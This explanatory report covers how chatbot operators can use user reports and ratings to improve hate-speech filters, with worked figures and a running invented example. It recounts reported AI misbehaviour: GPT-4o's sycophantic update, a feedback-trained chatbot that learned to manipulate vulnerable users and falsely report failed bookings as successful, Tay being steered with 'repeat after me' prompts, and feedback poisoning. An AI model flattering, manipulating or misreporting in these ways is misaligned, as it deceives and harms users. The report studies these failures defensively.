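Harmless texts that resemble hateful ones are just as important, because they keep the filter from treating a shared phrase as hateful by itself. OpenAI's filter made this mistake with "all immigrants". Of the 21 training texts that contained the phrase, 17 were hateful. One of the few harmless ones was a warning that threatening to kill all immigrants leads to jail. The filter also gave high scores to texts containing a "#", probably because many of its hateful examples were tweets.

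For the Orrinite case, good look-alikes would include an advertisement for people who repair lamps, a teacher's explanation of the insult, an Orrinite's complaint about hearing it, and an Orrinite joke that uses it affectionately. Labellers may disagree about the joke, and staff should find that out before the filter starts blocking it.

### Choosing what to change

The operator can change six things, which differ in how quickly they take effect and how much they cover. The times below are rough estimates.

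| Change | Time | What it affects | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Minutes | All new replies from this bot, if the chatbot follows the instruction | Unrelated answers change too |
| Threshold | Minutes | Every text that scores between the old and new thresholds | Many more harmless replies blocked, or more hateful ones passed |
| Policy text | Hours | Everything the new wording covers, if the filter is a guard model | Loose wording affects other topics |
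| Stored examples | Hours | Texts that resemble the examples | Little effect on new wording |
| Retraining the filter | Days or weeks | New versions of the same idea, in every product that uses the filter | Worse results on older cases |
| Retraining the chatbot | Weeks or months | What the chatbot writes, even without a filter | Changes in its other abilities and refusals |

The operator can remove the instruction about tone and, if the filter is a guard model, add a sentence to its policy explaining when "lamp people" refers to Orrinites. Both changes can be made the same day, and they make more sense than lowering the threshold, since catching a reply that scored 0.08 would mean blocking almost anything remotely suspicious. The labelled examples can then go into the next retraining, which may also help the filter recognise similar insults that nobody has reported yet.

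### Testing and releasing the new version

Before release, staff run the new version of the filter on a regression set, a stored collection of past failures and harmless look-alikes. They add the reported reply to this set permanently. They should also add some of the new variants and keep those out of the training data, because a filter can memorise its training texts and still miss a slightly different one.

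Staff also need a rule for when to accept a change. In *Lattice*, Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026) present a system that edits a filter's written rules after misses and false alarms. It keeps an edit only if F1 does not fall, and otherwise restores the earlier rules. Starting from 100 labelled conversations, it reduced 23 rules to 6 while F1 on those conversations rose from 82% to 93%. On 652 new conversations, half of them harmful, F1 was 91%.

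A change can pass a rule based on overall F1 and still harm one group. Suppose a regression set contains 400 hateful replies and 600 harmless ones, 60 of which mention Orrinites.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful replies caught | 360 of 400 | 372 of 400 |
| Harmless replies about Orrinites blocked | 3 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Other harmless replies blocked | 27 of 540 | 24 of 540 |
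| F1 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

F1 has gone up, but the new version blocks 20% of the harmless replies about Orrinites, up from 5%. This change would mostly hurt the group whose member made the report. The operator should set a limit on false positives for each group as well as for the whole set.

A regression set also contains far more hateful text than ordinary traffic does, so it cannot show how many alarms the new version will raise in use. Staff can find out by running both versions on live replies but letting only the old one block them. If the new version raises 10,600 alarms per million replies and the old one 10,000, staff can read a sample of the additional alarms before switching. They can then use the new version on a small share of replies and keep the old one ready in case something goes wrong.

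The last step is to tell the user what came of the report. Some companies apparently fail to do this. In interviews for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, a few users said they had reported harmful experiences and been met with deflection, blame or silence. Users treated this way have little reason to report again.

### What BlenderBot 3 learned from its users

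Meta ran one of the few public experiments in learning from chatbot users. In August 2022, it put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a website open to adults in the United States (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, *BlenderBot 3*, 2022). Users could rate each reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and could give a reason for a thumbs down, such as "off topic" or "inappropriate". Meta retrained the chatbot in large batches, so a single rating could not change it immediately.

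Xu, Ju and colleagues analysed the results in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). BlenderBot 3 already had an output filter, which replaced unsafe replies with a stock sentence. The researchers retrained the filter on labelled text from the deployment and tested both versions. The scores are F1 for unsafe text, in percent.

| Test | Old filter | Retrained filter |
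|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 deployment | 51.4 | 98.4 |
| Attacks on chatbots | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| Wikipedia comments | 84.0 | 84.4 |
| Standard unsafe messages | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Messages written to fool a filter | 86.2 | 78.7 |

The very large improvement on the deployment data overstates how much better the filter became overall. The old filter had been running during the deployment, so it had already missed every unsafe reply that reached a user, and the new version was trained on data from the same deployment. Xu and colleagues write that safety on the public tests was unaffected, but the score on messages written to fool a filter fell by 7.5 points. An operator with a regression set would want to know why that score fell before releasing the new version.

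The retrained chatbot also improved. Paid raters judged 94.4% of its replies good, up from 85.3%, and the share they found inappropriate fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. But training on general ratings of good and bad did not make the chatbot safer. In tests on a small version, 64.2% of replies in the most hostile conversations were safe before this training and 59.8% were safe afterwards. The share of safe replies reached 99.6% when the researchers trained the chatbot to change the subject in unsafe conversations but not in safe ones. The retrained filter scored these tests, so any hateful replies it missed counted as safe.

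Users' reports were rare and unreliable. Of about 2.76 million replies, users marked 2,272 as inappropriate, and the paid raters considered 45.8% of those good. Raters found 1.1% of a sample of the bot's replies inappropriate. If that rate held for the whole deployment, there were about 30,000 inappropriate replies, and users' reports identified at most 4% of them.

Paid labels were also more useful for training. A model trained only on users' ratings predicted whether paid raters would call a reply good or bad with 80.7% accuracy. Training on paid labels gave 88.8%, with only about a quarter as many labels. Adding users' ratings to the paid labels, after removing those from unreliable users, raised accuracy slightly to 89.2%. The comparison favours the paid labels, since the test measured agreement with paid raters, and it used only replies on which all three raters agreed. Still, it suggests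 that users' reports are better for finding failures than for labelling them.

### How OpenAI searched live traffic

An operator can also look for failures without waiting for anyone to complain. Markov and colleagues describe how OpenAI did this for its moderation filter, the predecessor of the one it offers today. Staff drew a large random sample of live traffic, masked personal information and scored every text with the current filter. They then chose texts for labelling in three ways:

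1. at random, to keep the sample similar to real traffic
2. from texts with high scores, which were likely violations
3. from texts with scores near 0.5, where the filter was least certain

After labelling, the researchers retrained the filter and started again. In an experiment, they selected about 2,000 texts in each round. With random selection alone, about three of these (0.17%) were hateful. With all three methods, about 62 (3.09%) were, so labellers read far fewer harmless texts for each hateful one they found.

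With the template examples described earlier, the filter scored 0.551 out of a possible 1 for hateful content. Adding 60,000 labelled texts from live traffic raised the score to 0.843. Without the labelled traffic, a technique for making the filter ignore differences between public and live text reached at most 0.491. About 95% of the training texts were in English, so these results are weak evidence about other languages.

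This method would probably have missed the reply about the lamp people. Its score of 0.08 was neither high nor close to 0.5, so only the random sample could have included it, and random samples seldom contain rare hate speech. Users' reports are most valuable for failures like this, where the filter gives hate speech a very low score. A good system would find most of its examples in live traffic and use reports to find the kinds of hate speech that the filter does not yet detect.

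### LiSA: learning rules from reports

Retraining takes time, and a small operator may never collect enough reports for it. In *LiSA*, Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, propose leaving the guard model unchanged and giving it a growing memory of rules. During the day, the guard model makes decisions and users report its mistakes. Afterwards, a more capable language model turns the day's reports into at most three general rules, each with a recommendation to allow or refuse.

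LiSA might turn a few reports about wells, illness and theft into the rule "Refuse text that blames lamp people for a community's problems." Software merges rules that mean nearly the same thing and counts how many reports support each rule (*s*) and how many contradict it (*c*).

A general rule can be too broad. Suppose it covers 100 cases, of which 70 should be refused and 30 allowed. Giving them all the same verdict gets at least 30 wrong. LiSA looks for groups of similar reports with conflicting labels and writes narrower local rules for them. One of the paper's examples is about telling other people that a friend went to a public lecture. One local rule allows this if the lecture was an ordinary talk, and another forbids it if the friend had joined a group with radical beliefs. For the Orrinites, one local rule might allow the phrase "lamp people" when the writer is explaining the insult,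 and another might refuse it when the writer is making an accusation.

When a new text arrives, the software retrieves up to two local and two general rules that are close to it in meaning. It always passes the local rules to the guard model, together with their counts, but passes on a general rule only if there is enough evidence for it. If no rule is available, the guard model decides as it did before.

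#### When a general rule has enough evidence

One supporting report is too little evidence to trust a rule much, even if the rule has been right 100% of the time so far. LiSA initially gives equal weight to every possible value of the rule's true accuracy, from 0 to 1. After *s* supporting and *c* contradicting reports, the possible accuracies follow the distribution Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*). LiSA uses a low quantile of this distribution as its confidence in the rule. At the 10% quantile, for example, there is a 10% chance that the rule's true accuracy is lower than the confidence value.

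With no contradictions, the calculation is short. If *q* is the chosen quantile, then:

confidence = *q*^(1/(1 + *s*))

At the 10% quantile, one supporting report gives a confidence of 0.1^(1/2), or 0.32, and ten give 0.1^(1/11), or 0.81. The paper uses the stricter 5% quantile and requires a confidence of at least 0.55.

| Supporting reports, no contradictions | 10% quantile | 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|
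| 1 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.549 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Under the paper's settings, a rule needs five supporting reports, and four fall just short. If one report contradicts it, the rule needs about seven supporting reports. An operator can set separate thresholds for rules that block text and rules that allow it, but Kim and colleagues did not show how well this works.

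#### What the simulations found

Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on three collections of cases about privacy and harmful actions by AI agents, none of them about hate speech. In the two privacy tests, the guard model judged 50 cases a day for ten days and received corrections for its mistakes. The researchers then tested it on new cases. To imitate unreliable users, they reversed 10% or 20% of the corrections at random. The table gives F1 averaged over "allow" and "refuse" decisions and over the three collections.

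| What the guard model could use | All corrections right | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| A checklist | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Similar past cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| General rules | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

When reports were correct, general rules helped more than stored cases, which is further evidence against repairing only the reported sentence. But a wrong report did more damage as a general rule than as a stored case. When 20% of the corrections were wrong, general rules did slightly worse than stored cases.

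LiSA held up better, mainly because of the evidence requirement. When 20% of the corrections were wrong, removing that requirement lowered LiSA's score from 0.917 to 0.854. Judging rules by their plain success rate instead, which makes a rule with one supporting report look perfect, gave a score of 0.883. When all the corrections were right, the evidence requirement made little difference, and the local rules contributed most of the gain.

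An important limitation of the simulations is that the guard model received a correction for every mistake it made, whereas BlenderBot 3's users reported only a small fraction of its inappropriate replies. The wrong corrections in the simulations were also independent of one another, but a group of trolls can send ten false reports that all support the same bad rule. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be delayed, related to one another or wrong in a consistent direction.

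People can see and report a hateful post from a public bot, but nobody outside the company can see a harmless reply that the filter blocked. A rule for refusing text would therefore collect supporting reports and hardly any contradictions, however many harmless replies it blocked. An operator using LiSA to filter hate speech would have to label a sample of the blocked replies to find the missing contradictions.

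### What the developers disclose

Published policies confirm that developers collect feedback, but they do not describe a process like the one above.

OpenAI has a form for reporting content. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which is mainly about violence, describes automated detection followed by trained reviewers who examine the surrounding conversation. In it, OpenAI says it improves its detection in response to "observed usage", new risks and expert advice, but does not explain how a user's report changes a filter.

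Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is more direct about feedback. *Our Approach to User Safety* lists hate speech among the possible harms, admits that the company's filters produce both false positives and false negatives, and says that users' feedback will "play a key role" in improving them. Anthropic can also make its filters more sensitive for users who repeatedly break the rules, in effect lowering a threshold. The company does not say how many reports it receives or how many lead to changes.

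Google pays outsiders who find certain security faults in its AI products. According to Longpre and colleagues, complaints about content fall outside that programme and go through separate channels. LiSA is a research method tested in simulations, and the paper does not describe what Google does with reports from users of its chatbot, Gemini.

xAI says the least about filters, although it publicly thanked users for their help in July 2025. Its privacy policy, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, allows the company to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to "develop and improve" its service. That could mean training the chatbot, adjusting a filter or redesigning a button. Stanford's researchers gave xAI no points for disclosing which data from its users went into its models. An older version, xAI's *Privacy Policy* (2024), said that the company might collect feedback even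 from people who had opted out of training.

To improve disclosure, a company could report how many complaints about hate speech it received, what share its reviewers upheld, how long fixes took, and how the filter's false positives and false negatives changed afterwards. It could do this without publishing the hateful texts or revealing how to evade the filter.

### Structured reports from outsiders

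A fault in one company's filter often exists in others. If one filter misses the phrase "lamp people", other companies' filters probably miss it too, but the reader who reported it told only one operator. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors.

Longpre and Appel made several proposals for changing this in March 2025, on behalf of a group of 34 researchers:

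- a standard report form covering the system, the time, the fault, how to reproduce it and the policy it breaks
- a promise by companies not to sue researchers who follow the rules in good faith
- rewards for finding faults, including safety problems as well as security holes
- a central body that passes each report to every company affected

The promise not to sue matters because a company's terms of service may forbid automated testing, which a researcher needs to measure how often a chatbot writes something hateful. A central body could also delay publication until companies had repaired their filters. Otherwise, people would learn from a public report which new insult gets through.

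Longpre and colleagues have since built a system along these lines, also called FLARE-AI. It starts with three yes-or-no questions, requires six answers and accepts up to 30. The reporter can then choose which developers, security agencies and public databases should receive the report. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released it as a demonstration on 1 July, when it delivered reports to only a few organisations (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026).

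This kind of form suits researchers better than someone who has just read an insult about their religion. WeAudit, a 2025 tool, instead lets users examine a system together with others in their community and send reports that developers can act on, according to *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026). A group of Orrinites could explain what "lamp people" means and supply both hateful and harmless examples, which would save the operator much of the work of collecting and labelling them.

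In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI also commit to giving users and others a clear way to report serious incidents. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a company must notify the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and its report must include a root cause analysis and the corrective action taken. A single insult would rarely count as a serious incident, so operators will still handle most reports of hateful replies under their own procedures.

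## When does user feedback mislead?

Users never report most hateful output, and reports are least likely in private chats, where the only person who sees the output may have asked for it. Hostile users can also send false reports. Ratings are even riskier, because people tend to like replies that agree with them, and a chatbot trained on those ratings can learn to agree with bigoted users. To limit these problems, operators can sample outputs at random, track how reliable each reporter is, and let trained reviewers decide what counts as hateful.

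### Who reports and who stays silent

If a public bot posts that wells go bad wherever the lamp people settle, any Orrinite who sees the post can report it. In a private chat, only one person reads the same sentence, and that person may have asked for it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which concerns platforms for user-generated content, points out that some users do not report content they seek out. An operator might therefore receive no complaints about a chatbot that writes hateful leaflets on request.

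Bystanders often don't report harmful content either. Enock, Margetts and Bright (2025), in *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online*, cite a finding by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, that only 20% of UK internet users had reported the last harmful content they came across. In five experiments of their own, they asked Americans to read invented comments under a news story and flag any they found offensive and would normally report. In one, 316 Democrats and Republicans each saw 24 abusive comments, such as a call to hang all supporters of a party, and 24 mildly critical ones.

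Participants who had been asked to look for abuse flagged about half of the abusive comments. People probably report less in real life, where nobody has just asked them to look. Participants were also 17% to 63% more likely to flag abuse aimed at their own side than abuse aimed at the other side. The sides were political parties and camps in disputes over vaccines, climate change and abortion, so the bias may be larger or smaller for religion or ethnicity.

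This bias alone would not stop hate speech against a small group from being reported. Suppose 1,000 people see a hateful post, and 3% of the targeted group's members report it, compared with 2% of everyone else. If the group makes up 40% of the audience, the post draws about 24 reports. If it makes up 1%, the post still draws about 20. But if the post uses an insult that only the group understands, nobody else reports it, and the expected number of reports falls to 12 for the larger group and 0.3 for the smaller one.

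An operator who waits for several complaints before acting will miss hateful posts that few people report. *A Civics-oriented Approach to Understanding Intersectionally Marginalized Users' Experience with Hate Speech* (2024) quotes a participant who believed that Facebook needs many reports before it deletes an account, though Facebook's actual rules may differ. The study argues that such thresholds are unfair to small groups, such as women from Indigenous communities, and that a coordinated attack can discourage its target from reporting at all.

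Languages with few speakers have a similar problem. A bot that answers in one will draw few reports, and the operator may employ nobody who can read them. For small groups and small languages, one report should be enough for a person to review the reply. The operator can also pay members of the group or speakers of the language to test the bot, which would take some of the work off volunteers. In *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), a study of people who flag social media content, participants worried that marginalised groups carry more of the burden of reporting.

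### Why fewer reports may not mean less hatred

The number of reports depends on how much hateful text the chatbot writes and on how often somebody complains about it:

reports = hateful replies × average reports per hateful reply

Suppose a bot writes 200 hateful replies in March and receives 20 reports, an average of 0.10 per reply. In April it writes 240 and receives 12 reports, an average of 0.05. Reports fell by 40% while hateful replies rose by 20%. Users may have stopped reporting because nobody answered their earlier complaints, or the operator may have moved the report button. Orrinites may have left the platform, or more of the hatred may have moved into private chats.

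Random sampling avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on complaints. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* describes a daily estimate of prevalence, the share of content users see that breaks a policy. Software samples records of what users saw, and a language model labels the sample, with ongoing checks on label quality. Across policies, prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

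Because hate speech is so rare, the software can sample texts with high filter scores more heavily, as OpenAI did when it searched live traffic, and correct for this afterwards by weighting each text. For example, a text that had a 10% chance of selection counts as ten texts. The numbers below are invented and cover a million replies.

| Filter score | Replies | Share sampled | Hateful replies found | Estimated total |
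|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 10% | 50 | 500 |
| Low | 990,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 |

The estimate is 1,500 hateful replies, or 0.15%. Two thirds of it comes from a single hateful text among the low-scoring replies, where the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to about 5,600. The operator would have to label many more low-scoring replies to narrow that range. Finding that one text is still valuable, because the filter had missed it and perhaps no user would have reported it.

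### What Tay's users changed

Microsoft's Tay is the best-known case of hostile users corrupting a chatbot, but how they did it is only partly clear. According to Veale, Microsoft first trained Tay on inoffensive text and designed it to learn from the people it talked to. Tay denied the Holocaust and called for a genocide of minorities in the United States before Microsoft withdrew it. The most damaging prompts began with "repeat after me".

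A bot that repeats words on command has not necessarily learned anything. It publishes the user's text, much as Grok did when it repeated abuse from users' profiles in August 2026, and may behave normally with the next person. If Tay had learned from these exchanges, it would have produced the same hatred in conversations with people who had not asked for it. Microsoft's Peter Lee blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" and a critical oversight by the company but, as PCWorld reported, did not explain how the attack worked. Many people believe that Tay both repeated the phrases and learned from them.

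These two faults need different fixes. An output filter can stop a bot from repeating slurs, whoever supplied them. To stop a bot from learning them, the operator needs a delay between collecting feedback and training on it, so staff can inspect the data. Meta had such a delay with BlenderBot 3, which it retrained only in large batches.

### False reports

Hostile users can also use the report button against the people it is meant to protect. Suppose 300 people who dislike Orrinites report every friendly reply about an Orrinite festival as hateful. If the operator's software blocks any text with 50 complaints, or adds reported texts to the filter's training data as hateful examples, the chatbot will soon stop discussing the festival. *Cleaning Up the Streets* describes persistent concerns that trolls flag acceptable content in this way.

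The safest rule is to use the number of reports to decide how soon a reviewer looks at a reply, but never how the reviewer labels it. A trained reviewer who applies the written policy will reject a complaint about the festival whether it is the first or the 300th. Reviewers can also look for signs of a campaign, such as identical wording, newly created accounts or many complaints within minutes.

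When there are too many reports to read promptly, a reliability score helps to put them in order. A simple version is:

reliability = (upheld reports + 1) / (all reports + 2)

A new user starts with a score of 0.5. Someone with 45 upheld reports out of 50 scores 0.88, and someone with 2 out of 40 scores 0.07. YouTube tried a related idea in 2016 with its Heroes programme, which gave priority to reports from selected "trusted flaggers". The people studied in *Cleaning Up the Streets* had mixed views about giving some users' reports priority.

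Reliability scores can also penalize users who report a new insult before reviewers recognize it. If reviewers have never heard of "lamp people", they will reject an Orrinite's first reports about the phrase, her score will fall, and her later reports will go to the back of the queue. The operator should therefore recalculate old scores whenever reviewers learn a new insult, and read a random sample of reports from users with low scores.

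### Helpers and trolls

Reviewers cannot check every label if a filter learns from thousands of users. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta tested ways for software to find the helpers and ignore the trolls. They took messages that paid workers had already labelled safe or unsafe and assigned about ten to each imaginary user. Half of these users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls. The researchers trained a filter on 200 of the labelled messages and measured its errors on 1,000 correctly labelled ones.

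Their most successful method works as follows:

1. Split the labelled messages into parts and predict the labels in each part with a model trained on the others, much as OpenAI did with two halves of its data.
2. Discard everything from users whose labels disagree with the predictions too often.
3. Discard any remaining labels that disagree with the predictions.
4. Train the final filter on what is left.

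The table shows the final filter's error rate, counting errors on safe and unsafe messages equally, so guessing would give 50%. "Labels only" means the software skipped the second step and ignored who had supplied each label. The last column shows the error rate the filter could achieve if the software removed the trolls' bad data perfectly.

| Kind of troll | No protection | Labels only | Users and labels | Perfect removal |
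|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Does the same with difficult messages | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Marks everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Marks everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Often labels at random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Sends only difficult unsafe messages, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

A user's history helps because trolls usually misbehave more than once. But the software also throws away good labels. With the trolls in the first row, it found 83% of the wrong labels, but only 54% of the labels it discarded were wrong. When all the users were helpers, using their histories raised the error rate from 4% to 5%.

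Ju and colleagues also tried a gentler method that gives each label a trust score:

trust = α × agreement on this label + (1 − α) × average agreement on the user's other labels

Agreement is the probability that the model gives to the user's label, and α sets how much that single label counts. Suppose a user marks "Orrinites are dishonest by nature" as safe, and the model gives that label a probability of 0.4. With α at 0.5, the trust score is 0.65 if the user's other labels average 0.9, and 0.3 if they average 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.5, the software would keep the label in the first case and discard it in the second. This method left an error rate of 15% with the trolls in the first row, but did no damage when everyone was a helper. On 527 real messages from people who had talked to BlenderBot 3, a version of it found troll-like messages better than a method that judged each message alone.

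None of the methods improved on ordinary training against what the researchers call gaslight trolls (last row of the table), who supply coded hatred and always label it safe. The training data then contain no correctly labelled examples of such text, so the model has nothing to compare the false labels with. A person who gets a chatbot to write veiled attacks on Orrinites and approves each one is doing much the same thing.

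Another weakness of the method is that it treats users as reliable when their labels match the model's. If an Orrinite marks sentences about "lamp people" as hateful, but the model had no examples of the insult in its training data, their labels may differ and the software might discard hers as a troll's. An operator should have a person read a sample of the discarded labels, especially those from small groups. The method would also work poorly against a campaign that used many new accounts to file one report each, because those accounts would have no history.

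### Why people approve of bad replies

A user who reports a reply is claiming that it broke the rules, but a rating shows only whether the user liked it. Someone who asks for an insult about Orrinites may give a fluent one a thumbs up and a refusal a thumbs down, so both ratings would be honest but wrong as safety labels.

For *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected 3,840 judgements of chatbot replies from 480 people. Each participant read a request along with a harmless or malicious reason for making it. One request in the researchers' collection is for classic jokes, either for a light-hearted book or to rework into ones that might offend certain groups. Participants preferred full answers whatever the reason. They were only acting out the motives, but real users who want hateful text have even more reason to be annoyed by a refusal.

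User behavior after a refusal shows a similar but less consistent pattern. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured how a refusal affects whether the user writes again by comparing real conversations in which a chatbot refused a request with others in which it answered an almost identical one. Kireyev could measure the effect precisely for 13 combinations of a model and a user group. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by about 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six there was no clear effect. Kireyev also cites a 2025 study of about 50,000 votes in which refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of comparisons, against 36% otherwise.

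An operator who trains a chatbot on approval can teach it that refusing is usually a mistake. Suppose a user writes that Orrinites cannot be trusted, and the chatbot has two possible replies. Training rewards each reply with a weighted average of a policy score and an approval score.

| Reply | Policy score | Approval score | Reward with 20% weight on approval | Reward with 60% weight on approval |
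|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Politely disagrees | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

Training favours a reply that disagrees with the user when approval has the smaller weight. Switching to the larger weight makes it favour the bigoted reply, even though the user and the policy stay the same.

### OpenAI's sycophancy failure

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

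Before release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' positive signals. It completed the release on 25 April, changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the harm, and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI has since promised to block a release over behaviour problems even when ratings look good, and to give more weight to expert testing.

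OpenAI does not mention hate speech in this account, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. But a chatbot that fuels a user's anger could easily fuel anger about Orrinites. Musk's remark that Grok was "too eager to please" describes similar behaviour, although xAI traced that failure to instructions, not to training on ratings.

### When a chatbot learns whom to please

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by another language model. The model was fairly sycophantic about politics from the start, and training made this worse. It learned to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme.

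In another test, the users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and only some of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging it. Even when just 2% of users did so, the chatbot learned to recognise them from details about their character and encouraged them, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. The training did not change its scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy.

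If a chatbot learned to flatter bigots in the same way, a test with neutral questions would miss it. An output filter might miss it too, because most filters wouldn't flag a sentence like "You're right to worry about who is moving in upstream." Operators need to run test conversations in which the user is openly hostile to a group and compare the answers with those given to a neutral user.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. In a ticket-booking test, the chatbot stopped telling users that a failed booking had succeeded and instead tried to talk them out of booking. Real users may be harder to exploit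 than these simulated ones, so the experiments are better evidence that the problem can arise than of how common it is.

Keeping ratings out of safety labels is still sensible. The operator can first remove every reply that breaks the policy and then use ratings to choose among the rest. In the earlier example, the reply that agrees with the bigoted user would never reach the comparison, however much the user liked it. But the experiments suggest that this rule is not enough and the operator still has to test the trained chatbot.

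### How noisy is ordinary feedback?

People also give feedback within the conversation, by praising an answer, correcting it or asking again. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied such remarks in two large collections of real chats. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than requests chosen at random. When the researchers read examples, they found that users tended to praise the chatbot for answering inappropriate requests that it should have refused. In one collection, many of the praised requests were attempts to get round the chatbot's restrictions, and users praised the chatbot to encourage it to go further.

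Fewer than 3% of the chatbots' replies were refusals, and refusals were about equally common before praise, before complaints and in random samples, so most complaints were about poor answers. Training on improved answers based on the complaints gave mixed results. In one comparison, using the content of the complaints raised a small model's score on short questions from 6.38 to 6.86 but lowered its score on a test of longer, harder questions from 27.97 to 23.38.

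Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such results underrate feedback because language models judge them. They had two models revise 1,000 real answers with and without the user's complaint. Including the complaint raised the share of cases in which the larger model fixed the problem from 70% to 89%, and the smaller model's share from 26% to 53%. When only the revision that used the complaint fixed the problem, a language model judge preferred it just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. These figures depend on another automatic check, which agreed only weakly with human annotators on the real conversations.

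Their study also found that only 47.9% of the complaints contained something that should apply to all users asking the same question, so an operator cannot apply every complaint to everyone. Others were personal preferences, such as wanting a vegan version of a recipe. An operator can use a complaint that explains what "lamp people" means in every conversation, but should not act on one that asks the chatbot to be ruder about Orrinites. Sorting complaints takes a written policy and, for difficult cases, an expert reviewer.

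Even a very small amount of dishonest feedback can change a model's answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user's prompts and ratings could cause lasting changes in how a model trained on feedback answered everyone. Its examples were false facts, insecure code and invented financial news, not hate speech. Operators can limit how much any one account contributes to training and rerun the regression set before releasing a model trained on new ratings.

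### Do users prefer safer chatbots?

Approval and safety do not always conflict. In *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) gave new users of the Chai app one of five chatbots and counted how many returned after 30 days. The researchers worked for Chai, which has a commercial interest in showing that safety and popularity go together. An automatic classifier produced the safety scores, and the last column shows the change in returning users compared with the first chatbot.

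| Chatbot | Safety score | Returning users |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on novels and other literature | 50.5% | baseline |
| Also trained on safer literature | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| Also trained on users' edits, safe ones only | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| Also trained on all users' edits instead | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| The same, with a filter that rejects unsafe replies | 62.2% | +34.5% |

The filter in the last row made the chatbot both safer and more popular, with about 5% more returning users than the same chatbot without it. But training on all of the users' edits, which were their own rewritings of the chatbot's replies, lowered the safety score from 60.0% to 45.7%, the lowest of the five chatbots. That version still kept more users than the one trained only on safe edits.

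Lu and colleagues give no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Their safety measure also covers more than hate speech. They cite a 2021 study that found little correlation between how safe a chatbot was and how engaging people found it. That result fits Kireyev's finding that refusals had no clear effect in about half of the cases.

How a chatbot declines also affects what people think of it. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, replies that gave general information but left out the specific details requested cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. If a user asks why Orrinites ruin wells, the chatbot could describe the common causes of well pollution and leave out the accusation. A user who wanted the accusation might still give that answer a thumbs down, but the operator should not treat the rating as a sign of a fault.

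## What does deleting a hateful post afterwards achieve?

Deleting a hateful post keeps more people from seeing it, but on a fast-moving network most of its audience has usually seen it within a few hours. Deletion does not remove screenshots and quotations of the post or correct the fault that produced it. In July 2025, a name that Grok had given itself reappeared through a web search days after xAI started deleting the posts. Deletion can also destroy evidence that researchers and the people targeted may need.

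### How quickly a post reaches its audience

The simplest model of fading attention assumes that the rate of new views halves every *h* hours. Deletion after *t* hours then comes too late for this share of the views the post would otherwise have had:

share already seen = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Suppose a bot posts that someone should clear the Orrinites out of the valley, and the half-life *h* of the post's views is one hour. Deleting the post after ten minutes comes too late for 11% of the views, and deleting it after four hours comes too late for 94%. If the post would have drawn 20,000 views, deletion after ten minutes prevents about 17,800 of them, and deletion after four hours prevents 1,250.

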